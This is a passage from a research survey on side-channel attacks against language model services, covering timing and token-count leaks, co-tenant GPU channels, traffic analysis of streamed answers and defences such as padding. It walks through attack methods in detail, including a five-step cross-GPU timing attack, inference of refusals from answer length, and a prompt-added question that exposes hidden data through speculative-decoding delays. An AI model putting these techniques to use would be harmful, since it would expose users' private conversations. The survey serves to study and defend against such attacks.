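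Heavier load slowed short answers even more, because most of their response time was the delay before generation started. Seven-token answers took 2.6 seconds on average when eight requests arrived together, and 14.2 seconds when 56 did. An observer who had measured about 36 tokens per second under the lighter load would mistake the extra 11.6 seconds for roughly 400 more tokens.

Concurrent profiling works best when the load changes slowly. In the experiment, long answers took an average of 87 seconds under the heavy load. A burst of that length would affect only one or two of five measurements taken a minute apart, and taking the median would discard them. All the requests in each artificial burst arrived at the same moment, so ordinary traffic should be less extreme. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* also demonstrates its attack on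 requests that came one after another with gaps between them, and leaves simultaneous requests to future work.

### Later tests on newer models

The best-known later attack on commercial models, by McDonald and Bar Or in 2025, covered 28 models from major providers. It isn't a replication of the output token count attack, because it needs streamed answers.

One later study found almost no usable signal in unstreamed response times, but it tested for a much smaller effect. *KeyPooling* (2026) examined relays, which pass customers' requests on to a model provider, and checked whether response times showed that the provider had already stored the beginning of a prompt. Stored prompts save time only in prefill. Across 380 unstreamed answers, response times separated stored from new prompts with a score of 0.518, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary variation in answer length could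 easily hide such a small saving, whereas the token count attack relies on that variation.

The most relevant evidence on current commercial models comes from the same study by Barazandeh and colleagues, which was about deadlines rather than privacy. They asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 to accept or reject laboratory samples and let it choose how much hidden reasoning to do. Of the answers that arrived within 2.1 seconds, 96% used no reasoning tokens, while later answers used a median of 225. An observer who timed the responses could therefore have recognised many of the answers that involved reasoning, even though the visible answer was always a short verdict.

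With larger models, the response time also depended on how hard the decision was. Barazandeh and colleagues compared 160 easy decisions with 160 hard ones. The median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 on hard ones for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 1.3 to 10.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. Models answering without reasoning took about a second on both. Difficulty isn't usually a secret, and the researchers didn't try to infer it from the delay. But both increases are larger than the twofold variation in speed that Zhang and colleagues had to correct for in GPT-4o.

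## Can a neighbour on the same server read the token count?

A neighbour can estimate the token count under favourable conditions. In tests from November 2026, a program on one graphics processor (GPU) ranked a language model's answers almost perfectly by length while the model ran on another GPU, without observing any network traffic. The attack worked only when the model kept part of its data outside its own GPU and answered one request at a time. It failed against vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

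Cloud companies often rent the GPUs in one server to different customers. These customers can't read one another's data, but their programs share some hardware. When one program uses that hardware heavily, the others run slightly slower. A customer can therefore time their own program to find out when a neighbour's model starts and stops generating.

Unlike a network observer, a co-tenant can measure response time without network delay. But the attacks on translation and classification used the length of the encrypted request or reply as well as the token count, and a co-tenant sees neither length.

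### How one GPU can detect another GPU's writes

Song, Cao and colleagues describe the attack in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. Each GPU has its own memory, and the server also has a main memory, called host memory. If a model is too large for its GPU, the operator can keep some of the model's data in host memory (offloading). The GPU then fetches model weights from host memory as it generates, and writes intermediate results back. It uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write host memory without the main processor copying each byte. This traffic passes through a memory controller, the circuit that serves requests to the memory chips, so two GPUs that use the same controller can delay each other.

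Address translation adds to this traffic. An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) converts the addresses that a GPU requests into physical memory addresses, and blocks access to memory the GPU has no permission to use. The conversion tables are in host memory, with entries for each page (a small fixed-size block of memory). The IOMMU keeps recent conversions in a small cache, the IOTLB. If a conversion is not in the cache, the IOMMU looks it up in the tables. This lookup, called a page-table walk, can send several extra reads through the memory controller.

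The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker reserves a buffer of their own in host memory. They "pin" it, so that the operating system keeps it in place and their GPU can read it directly.
2. A small program on the attacker's GPU reads the buffer in a chain, with each read supplying the address of the next. The reads can't overlap, so the GPU's timer gives the delay of a single read, about 850 nanoseconds when the server is idle.
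3. While the victim's model generates, its writes and page-table walks compete with the attacker's reads, which become slower.
4. The attacker's software marks the start of an answer when the read time rises above its recent level, and the end when it falls back.
5. The attacker converts the duration into a token count, using a relation learned from an earlier run of the victim's program with known answer lengths.

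None of this requires administrator rights or contact with the victim's service. Song and colleagues also detected the slowdown from inside a container and from a separate user account, two common ways of isolating customers, but they tested the full attack on language models only between separate processes.

#### Evidence for the mechanism

The slowdown depends on how many different pages the victim writes to, as well as how much data it writes. When an artificial victim transferred 4 gigabytes per second to a small region of memory, the attacker's read times hardly changed. At the same rate over a large region, the reads took 80 nanoseconds longer. Page-table walks would explain this, because the IOTLB can hold the address translations for a small region but not for a large one.

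Switching off the IOMMU removed the effect, and switching it back on restored it. The two GPUs had separate IOMMUs and IOTLBs, so they could not have been competing for the same cache. The effect depended on whether the victim and attacker shared a memory controller. On a server with two main processors, a victim on the attacker's controller added 336 nanoseconds to each read, compared with 0.3 for a victim on the other controller. Song and colleagues didn't observe the page-table walks directly, and they acknowledge that switching off the IOMMU may have changed other parts of the data path.

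Only writes to host memory produced the strong effect, which limits the attack on language models because an offloaded model mostly reads. On one workstation, the victim's GPU read about 8 gigabytes per second and wrote about 1, which slowed the attacker's reads by only 6 nanoseconds. The attacker could tell fairly well when the model was generating, and detected nine of ten requests in one test, but could not estimate token counts. The results on answer length come from the two-processor server, where the effect was stronger.

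### How well the attacker could estimate length

Song and colleagues measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the answers in exactly the right order of length and about 0 if the order is random. When they fixed the length of each answer in advance, the correlation was between 0.95 and 0.998 for five models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. (A rank correlation measures only the order, so it doesn't show how many tokens the estimates were off by.)

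These models were slow, which helped the attacker. One offloaded victim model generated about three tokens per second. In another test on the same server, the attacker's program took at least 340 measurements per second, which would be more than a hundred per token.

In a more realistic test, each answer ran until the model ended it or it reached a limit of 256 tokens. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. But about two thirds of the answers reached the limit, so they had the same length, though their measured durations would still have differed slightly. With that many ties, the correlation couldn't have exceeded about 0.84 even if the attacker had ordered everything else perfectly, so most of the fall probably comes from the choice of test answers.

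All these correlations exclude runs in which the attacker failed to separate one answer from the next. Song and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the software matched fewer than half of the requests or found more than twice as many answers as requests. The attack succeeded in six of nine new runs, three on each of three larger models. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

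In another test, the attacker used timing to sort answers into short, medium and long. A cruder method, based only on how active the victim was, did equally well on most models, and timing was better only on Llama. An attacker who wants only a rough idea of length may therefore not need to measure durations carefully.

### Inferring a refusal

Song and colleagues then tried to infer from the duration whether the neighbour's user had made a prohibited request. Some models refuse such requests in a sentence or two but answer permitted ones at length, so a short burst of activity suggests a refusal. The attacker classified each answer by comparing its duration with a threshold.

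The results below are balanced accuracies, which average the share of refusals and the share of ordinary answers that the attacker classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Were refusals shorter? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Yes | 0.955 on 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 0.65 and 0.82 on two runs; the third run failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes, by 90 to 120 seconds | No better than guessing on one run; the other two failed |
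| Mistral-7B | No | No difference to detect |

The attack failed on Mistral and Llama for different reasons, which illustrate that an attribute leaks only if it affects the token count and the count affects the measured time. Mistral refused only two of 22 prohibited requests and answered the rest at full length. The attacker could estimate the length of its answers very well (with a correlation of 0.997 in the earlier test), but the length contained no information about refusals. Llama's refusals were much shorter than its answers, so the length did contain that information, but the attacker couldn't reliably recover the durations from the noisy read times.

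If refusals are rare, most flags would be false alarms, as with rare verdicts in classification. If a model refuses 1% of requests, only about 18% of the flagged answers would be real refusals, even if the attacker classified 95.5% of refusals and 95.5% of other answers correctly.

The victims here also answered without long hidden reasoning, which can make even a brief refusal take a long time.

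### Which systems are exposed?

The attack needs a model that writes to host memory fairly continuously. Song and colleagues found such writes in two programs for running models, Hugging Face's transformers and SGLang, when the programs offloaded model weights to host memory. But heavy offloading could weaken the signal. One 7-billion-parameter model took about 1.3 seconds per token, so its writes were too sparse for the attacker to detect it.

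vLLM gave the attacker nothing. Song and colleagues combined it with LMCache, an add-on that moves stored intermediate results to host memory, and tried four configurations to provoke a leak. In one, the server handled 48 requests at once and its writes peaked at more than 8 gigabytes per second. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker's ability to tell whether the model was active was between 0.495 and 0.497. A possible reason is that vLLM and LMCache write in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with long pauses, so the average load stays low. The successful SGLang test ran on a different server, however, so burstiness may not be the whole explanation.

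Busy services are also hard to attack because requests that arrive close together merge into one. The attacker could separate requests at least a couple of seconds apart, but not those one second apart or closer. When the victim generated two answers at a time, the attacker's software found only two periods of activity in 60 requests. This version of the attack therefore mainly threatens a lightly used model on shared hardware, such as one a small company runs for its own staff.

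The host memory must also be under load, or the slowdown is too small to detect. An attacker can create this load. On an idle server, doing so raised the number of test periods with a detection from 0 to 30 out of 30. But the attacker pays for the resources this uses, and the operator might notice the load.

Offloading may become more common as operators try to fit more models onto expensive hardware. *C2CServe* (2026) describes a system that keeps model weights in host memory so that several models can share one GPU, and reports that the models slowed one another down on the link between GPU and host memory. But that system mostly moves weights into the GPU, and Song and colleagues found little signal from such reads in their tests.

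### Two hardware defences

Holding back the finished answer doesn't help against a neighbour who times the generation itself. Song and colleagues tested two defences that work on the hardware instead.

The more convincing defence is to place customers who don't trust one another on separate memory controllers. In the test on the two-processor server, this reduced the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3, which leaves an attacker almost nothing to measure. But the operator has to know which GPU uses which controller, and has less freedom in assigning customers to GPUs. Song and colleagues didn't measure how much this would burden the operator.

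The other defence, footprint flattening, makes the victim touch the same amount of memory whatever it is doing. Without it, an attacker could tell a small memory region from a large one with a balanced accuracy of 0.96. When the victim padded its memory use by 64 mebibytes (MiB), the attacker's accuracy fell to 0.70, even though the attacker had retrained on the padded traffic. With 256 MiB of padding, accuracy fell to 0.47, no better than guessing.

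This test used artificial workloads and hid the size of the memory region, whereas the attack on answer length uses how long the victim writes to memory. To hide that duration, the victim would presumably have to keep writing after the answer had ended, which would use memory bandwidth all the time. Song and colleagues haven't measured the full overhead on a real service and don't claim that it is low.

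Switching off the IOMMU also removed the signal on the workstation, but it would remove the protection that stops a GPU from accessing other customers' memory. Song and colleagues switched it off only to investigate the mechanism. When they published, they planned to report the leak to hardware and cloud companies but had not yet done so.

### Neighbours on the same GPU

Customers can also share a single GPU. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own computing units, cache and memory channels. Two research groups have estimated token counts in one instance from another, although Nvidia presents the instances as strongly isolated.

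In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) attacked Nvidia's GH200, a module that combines a main processor with a GPU. Hardware counters track how often a program on the GPU accesses data in the main processor's memory. After 256 accesses, the driver (the software that controls the GPU) moves a 64-kilobyte page of that data into GPU memory. All customers on the module share the driver, so the attacker's page has to wait if the driver is busy with the victim's program.

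The attacker accesses a page 256 times to request the move, then counts how many more accesses it takes until the page arrives. On an idle machine, it typically takes 20 to 30 more. A page that has moved is no longer useful, so the attacker continues with a new one. This method produced more than 15,000 measurements per second.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested length estimation by running Google's Gemma 3 1B on 20 short prompts, one at a time. The prompts had 8 to 18 tokens and the answers 9 to 128. The attacker looked for the distinctive delays that occur when the victim's program shuts down after its answer, and used a straight-line fit to convert their position in the recording into a token count. On recordings not used for the fit, the estimates accounted for 92% of the variation and were off by 4.6 tokens on average. The count combined input and output tokens, but nearly all the variation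 came from the output because the prompts were so short.

A real service would be harder to measure. It normally keeps its model running between requests, so no shutdown would mark the end of an answer. The test model was also very slow. In the run times that Nazaraliyev and colleagues list, each additional token took about 0.3 seconds, so an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to about 1.5 seconds. At 39 tokens per second, the speed that Barazandeh and colleagues measured for a much larger model, the same timing error would be nearly 60 tokens.

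Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue, because the information is coarse and customers who don't trust one another don't share NVLink, the connection between the processors. The researchers reply that the attack doesn't require a shared NVLink, since the delay arises in the driver. They suggest giving each instance its own counters and isolating its use of the driver, but haven't tested either change.

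#### Estimating input and output separately

In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) found a leak between MIG instances on the H100, a common data-centre GPU. Programs run on a GPU as a series of small jobs called kernels. Launching a kernel triggers a memory barrier, an operation that makes the GPU finish earlier memory accesses before later ones. A barrier in one instance slows a particular type of read in the others, so an attacker who times such reads can see when the victim launches kernels.

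Prefill and decode produce different patterns of launches, so the attacker can measure them separately and estimate the number of input tokens from prefill and output tokens from decode. These estimates could make up for not seeing the network traffic. In translation, for example, the attacker could use the ratio of output to input tokens in much the same way as the byte ratio.

This leak may also affect more systems than the one between separate GPUs, because every model launches kernels, whether or not it uses host memory. Gu and colleagues reported this leak to Nvidia in June 2025, and Nvidia asked them to keep it confidential until October.

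#### From length to content

Some neighbours can recover much more than the length. *SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack, on a GPU without MIG, against models that use sparse attention, which saves time by using only the most relevant earlier tokens at each step. The choice of tokens affects which parts of memory the GPU reads, and a spy program on the same GPU can detect this from its own memory delays. After training on known examples, the attack reconstructed responses with an average success rate of 87.3%. It works only if all the victim's prompts start with the same publicly known instructions.

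*I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attack on models running on a local computer. A spy program that shares the main processor's cache detects which row of a table the model looks up for each token. The attack reconstructs output better than input, because the lookups for the input happen in parallel. An attacker who can follow individual tokens also learns the token count, but has little need to infer a language or verdict from it.

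## What more leaks when the answer is streamed?

Streaming lets an observer see the size and arrival time of each piece of an answer, not just the totals. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers used these details to infer the topic of a conversation, identify which of 50 medical questions someone had asked, and sometimes reconstruct the wording of an answer. Some of these attacks work even on answers of equal length, so they don't depend on the total token count.

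If a service streams an answer in K packets, the observer gets a size sᵢ and a delay τᵢ for each packet. These add up to the total length S and total time T that are visible without streaming:

S = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K

T = τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K

If every packet carries one token, K is the number of visible tokens, so the observer can count them instead of estimating their number from T. The order of the sizes and delays gives the observer extra information, since two answers with the same K, S and T can arrive in different patterns. Researchers can cut all the answers to the same number of tokens to check whether an attack uses this pattern or only the length.

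### The length of each token

In early 2024, most chatbots sent each token in its own message without padding. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed that the message sizes therefore gave away the length of every token. Services typically repeated the whole answer so far in each message, so the length of the newest token was the difference between two consecutive message sizes:

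tᵢ = |mᵢ| − |mᵢ₋₁|

The sentence "I need more details about your rash." has token lengths of 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, counting the space before a word as part of its token. Many sentences can share the same sequence of lengths. For example, there are nearly 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ___ and a ___" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun.

To choose between them, Weiss and colleagues trained two language models to translate token lengths into text, using answers from GPT-4 as examples. They first split each answer at the tokens of length one, which are almost always punctuation (even "a" has length two, counting its space). One model reconstructed the first segment, and the other reconstructed each later segment using the previous segment as context.

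In a test on 10,000 answers from GPT-4, the attack reconstructed 27% of first segments almost exactly and inferred the topic of 53%. Over whole answers, the success rate was 38%. Weiss and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if its similarity in meaning to the original was above 0.5, on a scale where 1 is identical. They chose this threshold with a survey, but a reconstruction can pass it with a key detail wrong. One that changed alcohol's harm to "liver function" into harm to "sleep patterns" scored 0.66.

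The attack depended heavily on suitable training data. Its success rate on first segments fell to 28% for unfamiliar topics, and to 5% when the models were trained on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers. Sending tokens in pairs, as OpenAI's API did, reduced the success rate to 17.7%. Most of the vendors that Weiss and colleagues notified in February 2024 changed their systems within a month, some by adding padding.

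### The gaps between tokens

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) uses delays instead of sizes. The attack works because speculative decoding and similar methods produce predictable text faster. OpenAI seems to have adopted such methods gradually. The GPT-4 release of June 2023 answered easy and hard requests at the same speed, while the GPT-4 Turbo release of April 2024 was twice as fast on easy ones.

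In Carlini and Nasr's simplest test, the user asked either for the first 50 numbers in order or for 50 random numbers. They requested only 150 tokens each time, so that the length of the answer couldn't reveal the request. After profiling GPT-3.5 with 250 requests of each kind, they identified the request correctly 94.7% of the time.

The same method was right only 60% of the time on Claude 3 Opus, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. But each token had its own wrapping of about 150 bytes, so the packet's size showed how many tokens it held. Once Carlini and Nasr corrected for the grouped tokens, the method was right every time.

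An eavesdropper rarely knows that the user will send one of two exact prompts. In a more realistic test on ChatGPT's website, the attack distinguished medical questions from programming questions with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. Carlini and Nasr also had the two models write three-paragraph stories in ten languages. They kept only the first 400 packets of each answer and discarded shorter answers. The attack still identified the language 49% of the time for GPT-4 and 48% for GPT-4o, compared with 10% for guessing.

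The website tests don't isolate timing either. Cutting the answers removed the total token count, but the classifier also used packet sizes. If a packet holds one token and no padding, its size depends on the number of bytes in that token. The average over 400 packets would then reflect token density, which Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used to identify the language of a translation. The attack may therefore have exploited the same differences between languages without the total count.

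Profiles of token timing can also go out of date. Carlini and Nasr profiled four models and repeated the attack over a month. The attack kept working on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet but gradually got worse on GPT-4 Turbo. On GPT-3.5 it worked well for most of the month and then suddenly did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt can learn more. On open models that they ran themselves, Carlini and Nasr hid a number in the prompt and added a question asking whether it began with a particular digit. The small draft model always answered "no", while the large model usually answered correctly. When the large model's answer was "yes", it rejected the draft, and the next token arrived late. They had another language model rephrase the question until the delay revealed the right answer about 97%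 of the time, up from 56% with the original wording.

### The number of tokens in each step

With speculative decoding, a server may send all the tokens from one round in a single packet, so the packet is larger when the large model accepts more of the draft. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used the sequence of token counts per packet, such as 1, 3, 2, 1, to identify questions to a medical chatbot. These counts add up to the total, but their order carries extra information.

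The attacker knew that the user would ask one of 50 questions about diseases. For each question, Wei and colleagues recorded up to 30 answers and trained a classifier on the packet sizes. They tested four kinds of speculative decoding. At a low temperature of 0.3, the attack identified 78% to 100% of the questions, depending on the kind, compared with 2% for guessing. At a temperature of 1.0, which makes the wording vary more, it identified 24% to 99.6%.

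The attack was much less accurate when the attacker didn't know the exact questions. For rephrased questions, the best accuracy was between 19% and 40% on the three kinds tested. In another test, the attacker trained on a separate list of common diseases, and a guess counted as correct if the guessed disease had similar symptoms to the real one. The success rate was 23% to 36%, compared with 6% for random guesses from the same list.

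Packet size depends on both the number of tokens and the length of the words. To remove the effect of word length, Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same size, so packet size depended only on the number of tokens in each round. At a temperature of 0.3, the attack still identified 40% to 50% of the questions with one kind of speculative decoding and about 80% with another. The number of tokens per round therefore leaks information even without word lengths, though some of that information may come from the answer's total length, since Wei and colleagues don't report cutting the answers to equal length.

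Packet sizes also remain more informative than delays over a long network path. With the server more than 1,500 miles away, sizes were enough to identify 77.6% of the questions, compared with only 14.4% for delays. Simulated heavy load reduced the figure for delays to 6.4%, but packet sizes don't depend on load.

Users of a service can exploit the same pattern to extract its data. One kind of speculative decoding drafts tokens from a store of existing text, so any group of tokens that arrives together must be in the store. Wei and colleagues collected about 200,000 different sequences from the store in three hours by prompting the model repeatedly.

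### Recognising one topic across 28 models

The attacks on individual tokens work only when the server sends small packets, but grouping tokens doesn't always hide the topic. In 2025, McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 commercial models with a classifier that used the whole sequence of packet sizes and delays. They generated 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and sent each version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained the classifier on 80 of the versions and tested it on the other 20.

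They scored the attack by the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of relevant conversations that the attacker flags, and the score is roughly the average precision as the attacker lowers the threshold to flag more conversations. A perfect attack scores 100%, and McDonald and Bar Or say guessing scores 50%. The attack scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The table lists some of these models, with the best score from three types of classifier for each.

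| Model | Sizes only | Times only | Both | Tokens per packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 91.0% | 85.4% | 89.5% | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 17.7 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% | 2.2 |

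On the most vulnerable models, sizes alone were enough and timing added nothing. Timing mattered more for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent larger groups of tokens.

It isn't clear how much the total length contributed, because the classifiers' input showed where each answer ended and McDonald and Bar Or didn't repeat the test with answers of equal length. All the relevant prompts were also versions of much the same question, so the test was closer to recognising one question than to recognising every conversation about financial crime.

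#### Precision for a rare topic

Assuming 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one, McDonald and Bar Or projected 100% precision for 17 models at a threshold that caught 20% of the relevant conversations. For eight of these models, they still projected 100% precision at a threshold that caught half.

These projections are less certain than they look. At the threshold that caught half, the projected precision drops straight from 100% to 10.5%. One false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test conversations would produce this drop, because it corresponds to 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, against an average of 0.5 correct flags. "100%" therefore means that the test produced no false alarms, but a test of that size can't rule out a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, which would lower the precision to about 5%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading the projections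 conservatively.

#### Tests of three countermeasures

McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways to disguise the traffic. They reported the results for GPT-4o mini because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Countermeasure | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding on each piece of text | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

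The padding test used real traffic from Microsoft's servers, while the other two tests modified recordings of OpenAI's traffic. None of the countermeasures eliminated the leak, but McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably reduced it enough to prevent practical attacks with the techniques of the time. When a topic is rare, a difference of a few points in the attack's score can matter. In the main test, the attack scored 93.4% on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, but its projected precision was only 2.3% at a threshold that caught a tenth of the relevant conversations.

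In the simulations, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most other models. But Qwen2.5 Plus already sent 4.4 tokens per packet and still scored 99%, so grouping may protect less than the simulations suggest. Fake packets worked better against attacks that use packet sizes than against those that use timing. On Grok 3 mini, they reduced the score from 90.0% to 72.1% for sizes, but only from 70.4% to 66.7% for delays. They also doubled or tripled the traffic.

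After McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each streamed piece. Other providers declined to make changes or never replied. The scores for the 28 models all predate these fixes.

### Recognising the kind of request

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, from September 2026, covers a broader range of requests. The researchers sent 60 prompts 100 times each to ten open models on their own server, which produced 60,000 interactions. The prompts fall into six categories: summaries, code, maths, logic, technical explanations and adversarial requests. For each model, the researchers trained a classifier on 48 of the prompts and tested how well it categorised answers to the other 12.

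The abstract gives an average accuracy of 76.7%, but the detailed results are lower, at 65.1% with all traffic and 67.4% with the answers alone. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Using only the request's size and timing gave 51.7% accuracy, mainly because prompts in some categories are longer. A typical request for a summary was 1,388 bytes, while typical requests in the other categories were between 78 and 283 bytes.

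The researchers then tested which features of the answers carried the signal.

| Features of the answer | Accuracy with these alone | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 55.4% | 7.3 points |
| Packet size | 49.1% | 8.3 points |
| Rate | 42.2% | less than 0.1 |
| Volume | 37.1% | less than 0.1 |
| Order of packets | 36.6% | 1.7 points |

Volume alone gave about 40% of the attack's improvement over guessing, so the amount of text reveals something about the category. Removing volume from the features made almost no difference, because the more detailed features already contained that information. The benchmark doesn't test duration separately for prompt categories, so some of the accuracy from timing may come from the total time. But the classifier most often confused code with maths, even though answers in these categories differed considerably in length and duration. The gaps between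 their packets were similar, which suggests the classifier relied more on pace than on totals.

Each category had only ten prompts, so a different selection could change these percentages a lot. About 96% of the time, the same traffic also revealed which of the ten models had answered, which would help an attacker choose the right profile.

The benchmark also includes teams of AI agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to work on a shared task. About 86% of the time, their traffic revealed which of ten kinds of task they were working on. Without any information about sizes or volume, accuracy was still 54% to 59%. Their traffic pattern includes the pauses between many requests, so it can reveal the task even if the system doesn't stream any answer to a person.

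### What padding leaves exposed

Padding protects only the connection on which a service uses it. Suppose a company builds a medical chatbot on a provider's model. The provider pads the stream it sends to the company's server, but the server decrypts it, removes the padding and sends the tokens to the patient one by one. An eavesdropper on the patient's Wi-Fi then sees unpadded packets.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, found that popular software for building chatbots had no padding of its own. Of seven common arrangements, they considered only one fully protected, the chatbots that large vendors run themselves. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini grouped and padded their tokens into packets of several thousand bytes. The researchers didn't attack these chatbots, so they didn't test how well that padding works.

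They tested the other arrangements by sorting conversations into ten medical or ten legal topics, using either just the number of tokens in each group or that number and the length of the text. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Arrangement | Tokens per group: medical, legal | With text lengths: medical, legal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot, no padding | 73.3%, 54.5% | 98.2%, 92.9% |
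| GPT-4o's API, about two tokens per packet | 11.0%, 10.1% | 73.0%, 80.7% |
| Another company's chatbot, built on GPT | 11.2%, 10.5% | 92.0%, 89.2% |
| Chatbot built on a padded model (simulated) | 77.7%, 64.9% | 91.6%, 89.6% |

The number of tokens per packet revealed almost nothing for GPT, because nearly all packets held two. Text lengths did reveal the topic, and revealed more when another company's chatbot split the pairs back into single tokens. Zhang, Wu and colleagues had to simulate the padded model because the only API they knew to use padding was Cloudflare's. McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI and Microsoft had also added padding by late 2025, but the padding wouldn't protect a chatbot whose own server removes it.

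NetEcho also tries to reconstruct whole conversations. It finds recorded conversations with similar traffic, has a language model write text that fits the observed lengths, and tests its guesses by sending them to the same service. NetEcho reports an average success rate of 95%, but counts a conversation as recovered if the average similarity was at least 50%. In the medical test, the prompts all followed the same format, so the recorded examples had an average similarity of 0.86 to the real answers and 0.94 to the real prompts before any reconstruction.

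The legal test is more informative. Word overlap with the real answers was 0.63 for the recorded examples and between 0.62 and 0.94 after reconstruction. The lowest figure, 0.62, was for GPT-4o's API, so the attack didn't improve on the examples there. The similarity of the legal prompts rose only from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58.

### Which signals need streaming?

The table compares these signals with the totals that an observer can see even without streaming.

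| Signal | Does it need streaming? | What attackers inferred | Does the total token count play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total response time (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie) | No | Target language, result of a classification | Yes, the time is a measure of it |
| Total length of the encrypted answer (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie) | No | Target language | Only indirectly, since longer texts usually have more tokens |
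| Length of each token (Weiss and colleagues) | Yes | Topic and some of the wording | Very little, the sequence of lengths matters more |
| Gaps between tokens (Carlini and Nasr) | Yes | Which of two prompts; with packet sizes, topic and language | No, the answers had equal length |
| Tokens per step (Wei and colleagues) | Yes | Which of 50 medical questions | Possibly, the steps add up to it |
| Sequence of sizes and delays (McDonald and Bar Or) | Yes | Whether the question is about money laundering | Possibly, they didn't test it separately |
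| Sizes, timing and volume (*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*) | Only for the pattern within an answer | Category of the prompt | Some, but removing volume costs almost no accuracy |
| Tokens per group and text lengths (Zhang, Wu and colleagues) | Yes | Topic and approximate text | Possibly, they didn't test it separately |

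## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A service can stop the attack by delaying every answer until the longest expected one would have finished and padding all answers to the same size. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the delay would add 93% to the response time of the translation model Tower and about 13% for M2M100 and MBart50. They did not test their attack against a service with this protection. Measures with less overhead, such as asking for explanations of a fixed length or adding random delays, are less dependable.

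The attack works only if the private attribute affects the token count and the count affects the response time, so a defence can break either connection.

### Making the token count independent of the attribute

The output token count of a translation can reveal its language because tokenizers use more tokens for some languages than for others. To remove this difference, Zhang and colleagues propose a tokenizer with the same token density in every language. They haven't built one and don't know how it would affect translation quality. An existing model would usually need retraining from scratch to use it.

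It may be better for a tokenizer to use the same number of tokens for the same content in every language than to cover the same number of bytes with each token. If every token covered four bytes, a Russian translation would take about twice as many tokens as the English text, because it has about twice as many bytes. An observer could then infer the length of the translation in bytes from the response time, even if the service had padded the encrypted answer to hide it. If the same content always took the same number of tokens, the service would only have to pad the bytes.

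Developers of classifiers have more options because they can control the length of an explanation through the prompt. Zhang and colleagues changed the instruction "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation", matching the median length of the three-sentence explanations in their examples. They tested this on three tasks that leaked strongly (227, 391 and 879), using strengthening examples and giving the attacker exact token counts.

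| Model | Success without the word limit | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.3% | 80.3% |

On GPT-4o, the instruction removed most of the attacker's advantage over guessing. On Gemma it appears to have had no effect, but the table may use the wrong baseline. The table gives the average success rate on Gemma without the word limit as 79.3%, which is almost exactly the average over all twelve tasks. The detailed results for these three tasks give 86.7%, whereas for GPT-4o they match the table at 88.2%. If 86.7% is the right baseline, the instruction lowered the success rate on Gemma by about 6 points, which is still a weak effect.

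The few-shot examples stayed the same in this test, so the prompt combined an instruction to write 60 words with one-sentence example explanations for one class and three-sentence ones for the other. Gemma may have followed the examples more than the instruction. A developer could also make the examples equally long, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the two changes together.

For models that don't follow the instruction, one suggested defence is to add examples that oppose the model's natural tendency. These examples can overcorrect and reverse the difference, so a developer who uses them has to measure the token counts again after every change to the prompt or the model.

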